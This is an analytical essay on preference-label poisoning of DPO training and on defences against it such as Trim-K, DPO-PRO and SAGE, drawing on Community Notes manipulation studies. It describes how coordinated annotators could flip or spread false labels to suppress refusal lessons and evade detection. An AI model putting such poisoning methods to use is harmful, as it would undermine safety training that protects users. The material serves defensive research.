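*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, from October 2026, proposes two defences called Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K. Both build on Yang and colleagues' result that each flip in a log-linear model shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. The length of that vector is the pair's impact score:

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i, y_w) - \psi(x_i, y_l) \rVert$$

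Here $\psi$ gives the features of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ to prompt $x_i$. Swapping the answers reverses the vector without changing its length, so the developer gets the right score even if the label is already false.

The developer first chooses $K$, an upper limit on the number of false labels, and ranks all pairs by score. Trim-K deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. It doesn't try to work out which labels are false, only where a false label could do the most damage. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair at rank $r$ within the top $K$ a weight of

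$$w = e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$$

while all other pairs keep a weight of 1. With the paper's main settings, $K = 48{,}000$ and $\tau = 20{,}000$, the highest-ranked pair has a weight of 0.09 and pairs near the cutoff have weights close to 1.

The paper splits the resulting error into two parts. Let $F$ be the loss on the full, clean dataset, $F_{\text{def}}$ the defended loss with clean labels, and $\tilde F_{\text{def}}$ the defended loss with some labels flipped. Then

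$$\nabla \tilde F_{\text{def}} - \nabla F = \underbrace{(\nabla F_{\text{def}} - \nabla F)}_{\text{harm done by the defence}} + \underbrace{(\nabla \tilde F_{\text{def}} - \nabla F_{\text{def}})}_{\text{attack effects that survive}}$$

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, ten with a score of 2 and the rest with a score of 0.5. Without a defence, an attacker who flips the top ten can shift the average gradient by up to 0.2. If Trim-K removes those ten, flipping any ten of the remaining pairs can shift it by at most 0.056. But the paper's bound on the harm done by the defence is 0.25, so the defence could do more harm than the attack.

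The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and a small log-linear model built on fixed text embeddings, not a full language model. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the model's probabilities for 100 candidate answers diverged from those of a model trained on clean data, where zero means no difference.

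| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with regularisation | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with regularisation | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with regularisation | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
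| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

Trim-K's best result, in the middle column, comes from a test in which the attacker flipped exactly the 48,000 pairs that Trim-K deletes, so no false label survived. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, and Trim-K produced the same divergence on clean data. The test favours Trim-K, because an attacker who knew about the defence would flip other pairs.

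The targeted attack, which steers training towards a model the attacker has chosen, is more realistic in this respect. Only 42% of its flips fell on pairs that Trim-K removes. Trimming alone made the result worse, because it deleted many unflipped pairs and left most of the flipped labels in place. Regularisation, here a penalty for moving away from the starting model, gave the largest improvement. Adding trimming reduced the divergence only slightly further, from 0.130 to 0.118. The gain from regularisation may not help against suppression, because regularisation can bring a model closer to the clean one on average while weakening the lesson under attack.

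The last two rows support the theoretical worry about losses designed for random noise. Robust DPO, which was given the true share of flipped labels, did best against random flips. Against targeted flips, both it and Dr. DPO diverged more than three times as far as ordinary DPO. Dr. DPO gives more weight to labels that are already likely under the model, and by then these may be the attacker's.

Smaller experiments, with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, tested attacks that flip fewer labels. With 5% flipped, ordinary DPO diverged by 0.010 to 0.015 on a related measure and regularised Trim-K by 0.024 to 0.039, so the defence did more harm than the attack. With 30% flipped, regularised Trim-K did better than ordinary DPO on all three datasets. An attacker who wants to suppress one narrow lesson would probably flip far less than 5% of a dataset, and these defences look least worthwhile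 at such low rates.

### Weights that conflicting labels can't change

Trim-K still suggests a useful design principle, which is to judge pairs by a score, such as impact, that doesn't depend on their labels. Agreement filters, variance-based weights and losses such as Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO all depend on the labels, so an attacker can reduce a pair's influence by changing votes. An attacker who controls only labels can't make a rule based on impact scores discount a lesson, though opposing labels can still cancel each other in the loss.

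A developer could also count how many pairs the rule would remove on each topic before paying for any labels, because the rule removes the same pairs with or without an attack.

The principle offers less protection against contributors to open datasets, because someone who writes the answers can change the scores. Labels can also regain an indirect influence in a neural network, where the effect of a flip depends on the model's current parameters, which reflect the labels used so far. In a preliminary experiment with a small network, recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered regularised Trim-K's divergence from 0.115 to 0.106, but doing so could let false labels affect which pairs the developer trims next.

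*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) also sets each comparison's weight before its label arrives. In this setting, a system repeatedly attempts a task and a person compares each attempt with the same reference attempt. An attacker sees each honest answer and may flip up to $C$ in total. The method gives less weight to comparisons whose features are less familiar from earlier comparisons, because a single false label on one of these would move the estimated reward the most.

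Their system tries to do well in the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, not just on average. When the system knows how the environment behaves, its total shortfall over $n$ comparisons is at most of the order of

$$d\sqrt{\frac{n}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\alpha}$$

where $d$ is the number of reward features. Caring only about the worst tenth of outcomes makes the first term about three times as large and the second, which comes from the flips, ten times as large. False labels therefore matter more to a system that guards against rare disasters. In simulations of four attacks, the weighting consistently reduced the shortfall compared with the same method without weights.

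Ni and Lai's weights depend more on labels than fixed impact scores do, because earlier labels influence what the system tries next, and so which comparisons later count as familiar. The method could also slow the learning of a rare lesson, because its first few comparisons will be unfamiliar and get less weight, although their weight should rise as similar ones accumulate.

### Would Trim-K remove refusal pairs anyway?

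A refusal and a compliant answer usually have little text in common, so their features may lie far apart. If embeddings have length 1 and β is 1, as in the main Trim-K experiment, a refusal and a compliant answer with a similarity of 0.3 have an impact score of 1.18, while two compliant answers with a similarity of 0.8 score only 0.63. If these invented similarities are typical, Trim-K would delete refusal pairs first, even without an attack.

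The researchers embedded each prompt and answer together and cut the text off after 256 tokens (short pieces of text). About 35,000 of the 160,000 pairs had an impact score of exactly zero, probably because long prompts left no room for the answers. With this cutoff, Trim-K might remove refusals of short requests but keep refusals of long ones.

Counting the deleted pairs by topic would show whether Trim-K removes some topics more than others in a given dataset. If a dataset had 10,000 pairs, including 500 refusal pairs, and $K$ were 1,000, Trim-K would delete about 50 refusal pairs if it removed all topics at the same rate. If it deleted 300, the dataset would lose 60% of its refusal pairs, and probably more than 60% of their influence, because the highest-scoring pairs affect the model most. The developer would need to know which pairs contain a refusal, but not which answer the annotators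 preferred. The Trim-K experiments included Anthropic's HH data, which would suit such a count, but the paper reports only overall divergence.

If refusal pairs did rank high, the developer could rank pairs within each topic and remove the same share of pairs from each. This would spread the losses more evenly, but it would leave some high-impact pairs in the data, which would weaken the defence's mathematical guarantee.

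### Robust training and rare examples

Other defences discard examples based on how well they fit what the model has learned. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, studied a related effect in adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. They gave random labels to 15% of a dataset of handwritten digits. An ordinary network learned every label, including the wrong ones. An adversarially trained network failed to learn 997 labels, 994 of which were among the randomised ones.

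About 9,000 of the dataset's 60,000 training images had random labels, and the network rejected only one in nine of those, despite its high precision. It also rejected correct labels elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the strongest adversarial training in the comparison lowered accuracy on new images from 95.3% to 81.6%.

Sanyal and colleagues traced some of the new errors to unusual training photographs with correct labels. Each photograph closely resembled the misclassified test image but looked unlike the rest of its class. The ordinary network had classified both images correctly, apparently by memorising the training photograph. Adversarial training could not distinguish a rare kind of dog from a cat mislabelled as a dog.

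Small-loss selection, a common way to clean noisy labels, can fail in the same way on long-tailed data, where a few topics supply most of the examples and many supply only a handful each. The method keeps the examples that a partly trained model already fits well and drops the rest as probable mistakes.

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 pairs has 400 false labels on common topics and 100 correct refusal labels on a rare one. Partway through training, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to correct labels on common topics, 0.1 to the false ones and 0.55 to the rare refusals. The corresponding losses are 0.11, 2.30 and 0.60. Dropping the 400 pairs with the highest loss removes exactly the false labels, but a developer who overestimates the noise and drops 500 also removes all 100 rare refusals.

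These examples are only indirect evidence about preference training, because the experiments used images and adversarial training is not a defence against flipped labels. They are still a warning, since a refusal that appears in only a few pairs is the kind of example that a model has to memorise or learn slowly.

### A penalty on contested pairs

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a defence called DPO-PRO that depends directly on how annotators voted. Let $q$ be the share of votes for refusing. DPO-PRO allows for the possibility that the true share is somewhat different and trains against the value least favourable to the model's current preference. If the model currently favours refusing, it replaces $q$ with

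$$\hat p = q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

and if the model favours complying, it adds the same amount instead. Results below 0 or above 1 become 0 or 1. The setting $\rho$ controls the size of the adjustment, which disappears when the vote is unanimous.

Kim and colleagues show that this is the same as ordinary DPO with an added penalty for being confident about contested pairs. Their formula also implies that an attacker needs fewer votes to cancel a lesson. The table gives the best-fitting margin for refusing when all honest annotators would favour refusal.

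| Votes flipped out of ten | Ordinary DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $\rho$ at 0.1, flipping about 35% of the votes brings DPO-PRO's margin to zero, compared with 50% for ordinary DPO. This is a clear case of discounting, because the labels still favour refusal by nearly two to one and the model learns nothing from them. The weakness appears only if the developer has several votes per pair or a score from a judge model. When each pair has one yes-or-no label, DPO-PRO is identical to ordinary DPO.

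The experiments didn't include an attack of this kind. Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on the UltraFeedback dataset and weakened or reversed the preference scores evenly across it. They then used a reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers.

| Method | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
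| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The paper describes DPO-PRO as the best method at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but at 30% noise both other methods did better. At 60% noise, the scores favour the wrong answer on every pair, though never by more than 60 to 40. By the formula, DPO-PRO with $\rho$ at 0.1 has a best-fitting margin of zero on every such pair. It probably did best at this noise level because it learned the least from misleading data, and an attacker would want it to learn equally little from correct data.

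The same team applied the method to planning phone calls for a maternal health programme, where a language model turns instructions into a rule for deciding whom to call. With 30% noise, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 45.0% for ordinary DPO. Without noise, it won only 35.3%, compared with 55.0% for ordinary DPO. Because DPO-PRO did much better with noisy data than with clean data, its result may be partly due to chance.

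A second paper, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), explains why the team wanted a cautious method. Instructions such as "prioritize older individuals" are vague, and collecting more votes won't make them precise. A model should arguably learn little from an honest split over such an instruction. But DPO-PRO cannot distinguish an honest split from one that an attacker created over a plainly dangerous request.

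### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. A certificate is a proven upper limit on the damage that any attack within stated bounds can do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates such limits for an attacker who watches the model during training and chooses each false example in response. Such an attacker resembles a user who keeps giving feedback to a chatbot that its developer updates regularly. Each new example has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker, and the certificate limits the long-run average damage.

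The team tested its method on simple image classifiers, with the attacker supplying 1% to 5% of the examples. Three kinds of attack, including label flips, always did less damage than the certified maximum. The team also certified a simple reward model trained on ratings from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. A poor choice of learning rate or regularisation left the model much more exposed to attack, so certificates can help developers choose these settings.

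All of these models are linear, and Bose and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. But their approach lets the developer choose the inputs on which the certificate limits the damage, which would be valuable against suppression. The image experiments used the whole data distribution, but a developer could instead choose prompts about one class of dangerous request and obtain a guarantee for that lesson.

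Trim-K's guarantee is less specific because it limits how far the whole model can move from the one trained on clean data. The guarantee still holds if the $K$ pairs the developer deletes happen to be all the refusal pairs on one topic.

### Cleaning data from a few verified examples

Checking examples by hand gives a developer information that an attacker can't easily alter, but it takes a lot of work. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, show that even a very small checked set can help. They worked with images that an attacker had altered slightly while leaving the labels correct. Their checked set contained 22 images: two clean ones from each of ten classes, and two that an expert had confirmed as poisoned.

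The method, also called SAGE, uses a separate dataset to train a network that places similar images close together. It then scores each remaining training image by taking a weighted average over the verified set, where poisoned images count as 1, clean ones count as 0, and the most similar images get the most weight. It removes any image that scores 0.5 or more. In the main tests on 50,000 images, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned ones and kept the attack's success rate at or below 5%. It removed at most 2% of the dataset, though a third to a half of the removed images were clean.

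Defences that are equally effective against an attack can discard very different amounts of data. In one test, SAGE and a rival method called EPIC both reduced the attack's success to 5%, but SAGE removed about 900 images and EPIC removed about 20,000.

The choice of verified examples mattered more than their number. In one comparison, SAGE wrongly removed around 200 clean images when the verified examples covered every class evenly, and between 1,500 and 2,200 when Han and colleagues picked them at random. A developer cleaning preference data should therefore expect to lose refusals on any topic that the verified examples don't cover.

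SAGE could not find flipped preference labels without modification. An honest pair and its flipped copy contain the same text, so a method that compares only text would keep both or remove both. The features would have to record which answer the annotator preferred, for instance by subtracting the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's. The features of a flipped pair would then point in the opposite direction from those of similar pairs with verified honest labels.

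### Finding hostile labels among honest dissent

Developers can also look for suspicious annotators instead of suspicious pairs. Suppose honest annotators disagree with the majority on 10% of labels, each annotator supplies 100 labels, and an attacker wants to place 30 false labels on refusal pairs.

If all 30 come from one account, that account will dissent about 37 times, 30 times on purpose and about seven times among its other 70 labels. An honest account would dissent about ten times, with a standard deviation of 3. The attacker's account would be nine standard deviations above the honest average, so any routine check should find it.

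If the attacker spreads the same 30 labels over fifteen accounts, each account places two false labels and dissents about 11.8 times instead of 10, which is well within the normal range. Together, the accounts supply 1,500 labels, and honest annotators would dissent on about 150 of them. The attacker's 30 dissents replace the three that honest annotators would have produced on the same labels, so the expected total rises to 177. With a standard deviation of 11.6, the group is 2.3 standard deviations above normal.

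That is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce it in about one group in a hundred. The developer would also have to know which fifteen accounts to add together. Across 1,500 accounts, the 27 extra dissents are less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

Counting dissents by topic works much better. In a slice of 100 refusal pairs with three labels each, honest annotators would produce about 30 dissents among the 300 labels. If all 30 false labels fall on that slice, the count rises to 57, which is 5.2 standard deviations above normal, however many accounts submit them. Under the HelpSteer3 rule for three annotators, one false label on each of 30 pairs would also be enough to remove all 30.

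This test, like a count of removed pairs, works only if the developer knows the normal rate for the topic. Honest disagreement also clusters on ambiguous pairs, so real counts vary more than this calculation assumes.

### Checks that protect one lesson

Developers mix control questions, which are pairs with a known correct answer, into annotators' ordinary work. These questions easily catch careless annotators, but an attacker who lies about only one topic fails only the questions on that topic. If the topic makes up 1% of the work and an annotator gets five randomly chosen control questions, there is about a 5% chance that at least one covers that topic.

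A test question on the right topic is far more useful. If each of the fifteen hostile accounts answered one, they would all fail unless they recognised the test, whereas only one or two of fifteen honest annotators would fail. A developer can include such questions for only a limited number of important topics.

Relabelling sends disputed safety pairs to new annotators instead of discarding them. If 5% of the new annotators are hostile and honest ones choose the wrong answer 10% of the time, a majority of five would label about 98% of pairs correctly. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 500 refusal pairs, relabelling even 40% of the refusal pairs five times each would take only 1,000 labels. The new annotators must come from a separate pool, or the same attackers could vote again. HelpSteer2's publishers already added annotators when scores differed widely, but they did so to improve quality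 rather than to test resistance to attack.

A limit on removals per slice would stop a cleaning rule from deleting a whole lesson unnoticed. If a rule normally removes 10% of pairs, a developer could pause whenever it removes more than 16 from a slice of 100. An attacker who knew the limit could get only about six more pairs than usual removed without causing a pause. When removals exceed the limit, relabelling the pairs is safer than keeping them, because some may have false majority labels. The limit is less useful for very small slices. In a slice of 20, the rule would remove more than four pairs about 4% of the time even if all disagreement were honest.

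The experiments on Trim-K, DPO-PRO and SAGE didn't include any of these three checks, so they don't measure how well the checks work against coordinated labellers. The closest support is Han and colleagues' result on class coverage, which shows that attention to each category can greatly reduce the loss of clean data.

Testing each lesson after training is the most general safeguard, because it can reveal a missing behaviour whether the labels cancelled out, a filter removed them or Trim-K deleted them for their high impact. The overall divergence in the Trim-K experiments and the average win rates for DPO-PRO can't show which lesson is missing. A developer needs separate test prompts for each lesson, with labels that no outside annotator supplied. If refusals on one topic have become rarer, a second model trained without the defence would help show whether the defence was responsible.

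## Simulations of coordinated raters in Community Notes

No published experiment has used conflicting labels to make preference training discount a lesson, but researchers have simulated a similar attack on Community Notes. This system lets users of X attach short corrections, called notes, to misleading posts. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful, so a hostile minority can keep a good note hidden by making it look contested. In one set of simulations, a coordinated fifth of the raters hid every helpful note they targeted and barely affected the other notes.

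Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced their own versions. X publishes the code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the algorithm. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 88% of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025 had the status Needs More Ratings, so X was not displaying them.

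### How the algorithm chooses notes

Raters mark a note as Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). The algorithm models the rating that rater $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant for the whole platform, $i_u$ is how generous the rater tends to be, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political orientation. Their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way. The algorithm estimates all these values from the ratings alone. X displays a note only if $i_n$ is at least 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

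For an average rater, $\mu + i_u$ is about 0.34. Suppose all raters at +0.5 on the scale mark a note Helpful and an equal number at −0.5 mark it Not Helpful. The model fits these ratings exactly with $f_n = 1$ and $i_n = 0.16$, so the note stays hidden. If both groups mark it Helpful, $f_n = 0$ and $i_n = 0.66$.

In practice, notes with few ratings score lower than this because the algorithm penalises large values of $i_n$. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. If average raters are spread evenly across the scale, a note therefore needs 14 ratings, all Helpful, to reach 0.4. Two Not Helpful ratings out of 20 would keep it hidden, as would 10 out of 50. However many ratings it gets, the note stays hidden if more than 26% are Not Helpful. This threshold is close to the invented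 rule that keeps a preference pair only if 80% of annotators agree.

X also uses a separate filter for unreliable raters. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, it scores people by comparing their ratings with the final status of the notes, and ignores those who match it less than about two thirds of the time. Only notes that end up as Helpful or Not Helpful count towards this score, so a false rating doesn't lower an attacker's score if they keep the note at Needs More Ratings. Ratings of a note that X already displays usually don't count either, though they can still change the note's status.

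### Suppression by a coordinated minority

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. They gave every note a true helpfulness and a true bias, so they knew which notes the algorithm should have published. They matched the number of ratings per note, the number per rater, and the mix of Helpful and Not Helpful ratings to real data from X.

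The algorithm failed to publish many helpful notes even without an attack. When every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3% of helpful notes. With a realistic number of ratings, it missed 30% to 40% in the most favourable conditions and more than 80% when some raters were much more generous than others.

The researchers then added coordinated bad raters, who rated honestly except on helpful notes with a chosen bias, where they swapped Helpful and Not Helpful. Suppression of these notes began to rise when about 5% of raters were bad, and when about 20% of raters were bad, the algorithm published none of them. The share of all notes with that bias that it published fell from about 20% to 1%. Other notes were hardly affected, and the algorithm published slightly more of them.

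A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. In the simulation, $\mu + i_u$ averaged 0.42, so a Helpful rating raised a note's score by at most 0.58, which is 0.18 above the 0.4 cutoff. If about 18% of ratings are Not Helpful, the average falls below 0.4 however many ratings the note has.

Uncoordinated bad raters, who marked down any note they thought helpful enough to publish, made the system fail at a smaller share of all raters than coordinated ones did. When they made up about 12% of raters, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. They gave false ratings to about twice as many notes as the coordinated raters did, which may have distorted the algorithm's estimates more widely.

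The filter for unreliable raters removed most of these uncoordinated bad raters while they were rare, but it failed when they reached about the same 12%. Truong and colleagues attribute the breakdown to this failure, arguing that enough bad raters shift the consensus the filter uses to judge everyone. Their supplementary tests cast doubt on that explanation, because switching the filter off barely changed the results. During coordinated attacks, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

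Disagreement among honest raters made coordinated suppression easier. The share of bad raters needed to suppress 90% of targeted helpful notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from one side.

These results are good evidence about the algorithm's core, but weaker evidence about X. The simulated raters followed the same formula that the algorithm uses to interpret them, and the bad raters in the main coordinated test gave a false rating at every opportunity. The simulation also applied only the two basic thresholds for publication.

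### Coordinated down-rating on X

For CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism searched the messaging app Telegram for groups organising against notes. In March 2025, a channel called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its own X posts as not helpful. The post made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drug use. The note had become Helpful about three hours after someone proposed it, and it lost that status after about a day. The Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel, The General.

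This shows that people have organised to suppress notes, but not that the Telegram appeal caused this note to disappear. Nobody knows how many subscribers followed the request, and notes often lose their status without any such appeal. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later disappeared. Once a note was visible, ratings from people with views similar to its author's became more favourable, while ratings from those with opposing views became less favourable. The opposing ratings appear to have contributed substantially to the disappearances. Sincere opponents and an organised group could produce the same pattern, so the 30.2% does not measure manipulation.

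### Fabricated agreement and its cost

Selvam and colleagues at Stanford and X studied the opposite attack, in which a group gets a poor note published. The algorithm infers each account's viewpoint from its past ratings, so a group can build rating histories that make its accounts appear to disagree. When the accounts later support the same note, the algorithm wrongly counts this as agreement across political lines. In simulation, the inferred viewpoints of 100 such accounts spanned most of the range found among real raters.

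The team then used real ratings to calculate how many additional ratings would lift recent notes over the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores and up to 31.6% of all notes below the threshold. In unusual cases, a Not Helpful rating can raise a note's score. If a note's supporters all lean the same way and someone further out on their side rates it Not Helpful, the algorithm can attribute that rating to viewpoint and estimate higher support among neutral raters.

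The paper's cost model for manipulating one note is

$$C = c_m + n_v n_a c_a + n_v c_v$$

where $c_m$ is the cost of predicting how the algorithm will place notes, $n_v$ the number of ratings needed, $n_a$ the number of accounts needed per rating, $c_a$ the cost of keeping an account and $c_v$ the cost of casting a rating. With ten ratings, one account per rating, $3 per account and $0.05 per rating, the total is $30.50, almost all of it for accounts. A group could spread that cost by reusing the accounts on other notes, though this would make them easier to detect.

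In the model, the attack costs less when users can choose which notes to rate. If only a random 1% of users could rate each note, the attacker would need about 100 accounts for every rating, and the cost would rise to about $3,000.

The same method can also remove published notes. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of ratings could push many of them back below the threshold. In Laprevotte's test of 10,000 published notes on a reconstruction of the core algorithm, a single account with an established rating history could take down 24.4% of the notes, and five could take down 66.4%. These attacks need far fewer raters than the 20% in the simulation by Truong and colleagues, because the attacker picks the note and may only need to move its score slightly.

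### Safeguards beyond the core algorithm

X adds several checks to the core algorithm that the simulation by Truong and colleagues left out:

- X looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways. It can drop their ratings or recompute scores without them.
- It recomputes scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and notes that then score too low must collect more ratings.
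- A displayed note needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.
- X asks some contributors to rate particular notes and compares their verdict with the overall score. If the two differ too much, it does not display the note. Selvam and colleagues developed this check in response to their own findings.
- A published note may have to fall slightly below 0.4, for example to 0.39, before it loses its status, and X locks each note's status after two weeks.

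Most of these checks make publication harder, so they protect readers from bad notes but do little to rescue a good note under attack. The requested ratings can block a note that the wider crowd supports but, in the form that Selvam and colleagues describe, can't restore one that the crowd has wrongly marked down. Detecting similar accounts can help both to block bad notes and to protect good ones, while the lower exit threshold and the two-week lock limit attacks on published notes. No published study has measured how much suppression remains possible with all the safeguards running.

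Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose changing the core formula instead, replacing $i_n$ with $\rho_u i_n$. The weight $\rho_u$ is higher for raters whose ratings follow the estimated quality of notes after the algorithm accounts for their viewpoint. In tests that added coordinated attackers to real ratings, this substantially reduced how far the attackers shifted the targeted notes' scores. An attacker who rates honestly on all but the targeted topic could still get a high weight, much like an annotator who lies only about refusals.

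### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a rule that compares each new note with earlier ones. It records four measures on each side of the viewpoint scale: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. The rule publishes a note if its evidence is at least as strong on all eight measures as that of five notes X has already published. It rejects the note if the evidence for any note that X rated Not Helpful is at least as strong on every measure. The note must also have a minimum amount of support, and must still qualify after one more rating of maximum opposition.

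Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published, typically 0.9 hours sooner. It also published 35,945 notes that X had not. Raters whom X had shown notes at random gave favourable ratings to these additional notes 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for all the notes X published.

Laprevotte suggests running the rule alongside X's algorithm and displaying a note if either accepts it. An attacker would then have to defeat both to hide a note, but only one to publish it. The table shows the share of 10,000 targets that established accounts could change. The strict version also requires that a note still qualify without its strongest supporting rating.

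| Attack | Accounts | Core algorithm | With precedent rule | With strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a published note | 1 | 24.4% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Hide a published note | 5 | 66.4% | 52.5% | 55.9% |
| Hide a published note | 20 | 92.6% | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Publish a pending note | 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Publish a pending note | 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% | 11.9% |

The rule helps a great deal against one account but hardly at all against twenty. It also makes false publication easier. The strict version reduces that problem but publishes fewer additional notes. Similarly, in preference training, a developer who accepts pairs on weaker evidence will lose fewer honest refusals to conflicting votes, but may accept more pairs whose false labels teach compliance.

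### How far the findings apply to preference training

Community Notes and preference-dataset filters both withhold influence from contested items, so a minority can suppress a chosen target in either system. The simulation by Truong and colleagues most clearly demonstrates that such an attack can be selective. Honest disagreement should also make the attack easier in preference datasets, as it does in Community Notes. Under the 80% rule with ten annotators, for example, an attacker needs only two false votes instead of three if one honest annotator already dissents.

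The 5% and 20% thresholds should not carry over to preference training, because they depend on how many ratings each item receives. Simulated notes averaged 92 ratings, while preference pairs often have three to five labels. The next table gives the share of pairs that a filter would remove, assuming that a developer assigns annotators at random, honest annotators all agree, and attackers always vote the other way.

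| Attackers among annotators | Three labels, HelpSteer3 rule | Ten labels, 80% agreement | 100 labels, 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| 12% | 32% | 11% | Under 1% |
| 20% | 48% | 32% | 44% |
| 30% | 63% | 62% | 98% |

With 100 labels per pair, the filter removes almost nothing when the attackers' share is 12% and almost everything when it is 30%. With three labels, even a small share of attackers gets some pairs removed, but many pairs survive even when attackers are common. A hidden note has no effect on readers, but a model may still learn to refuse from a slice that has lost half its pairs. An attacker would therefore have to remove more of a lesson than these percentages suggest, or combine removal with false labels that survive the filter.

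The small numbers of accounts in the studies by Selvam and colleagues and by Laprevotte apply even less well to preference labelling, because those attackers choose what to rate. Ten hostile accounts on X can all rate the same note. If ten of 6,400 annotators were hostile and each pair went to three annotators chosen at random, only about one pair in 210 would have a hostile annotator. The simulation by Truong and colleagues is closer to preference labelling in this respect, since its bad raters received their notes at random.

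The paper's result for the rater filter is a warning for developers who score annotators by their agreement with the final label. Such a score can remove sincere people while the attack continues, much as a median can ignore an honest minority. The paper's other signal, a sudden fall in published notes from one group, is similar to a count of removed pairs by topic in preference data. Truong and colleagues caution that the signal is hard to use on X because the algorithm estimates a note's bias from the same ratings that attackers have corrupted. The count should work better for preference data, since a developer can sort prompts by topic from their text before anyone votes.

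User feedback on chatbots resembles Community Notes more closely than paid annotation does. Users decide which answers to vote on, they can organise elsewhere, and the developer may keep collecting votes after releasing a model. A developer could adapt X's newest check by asking randomly chosen users to judge certain answers and comparing their votes with those of users who volunteered. To protect refusals, the developer would have to use the requested votes to restore lessons that volunteers had marked down, as well as to block answers they had promoted.
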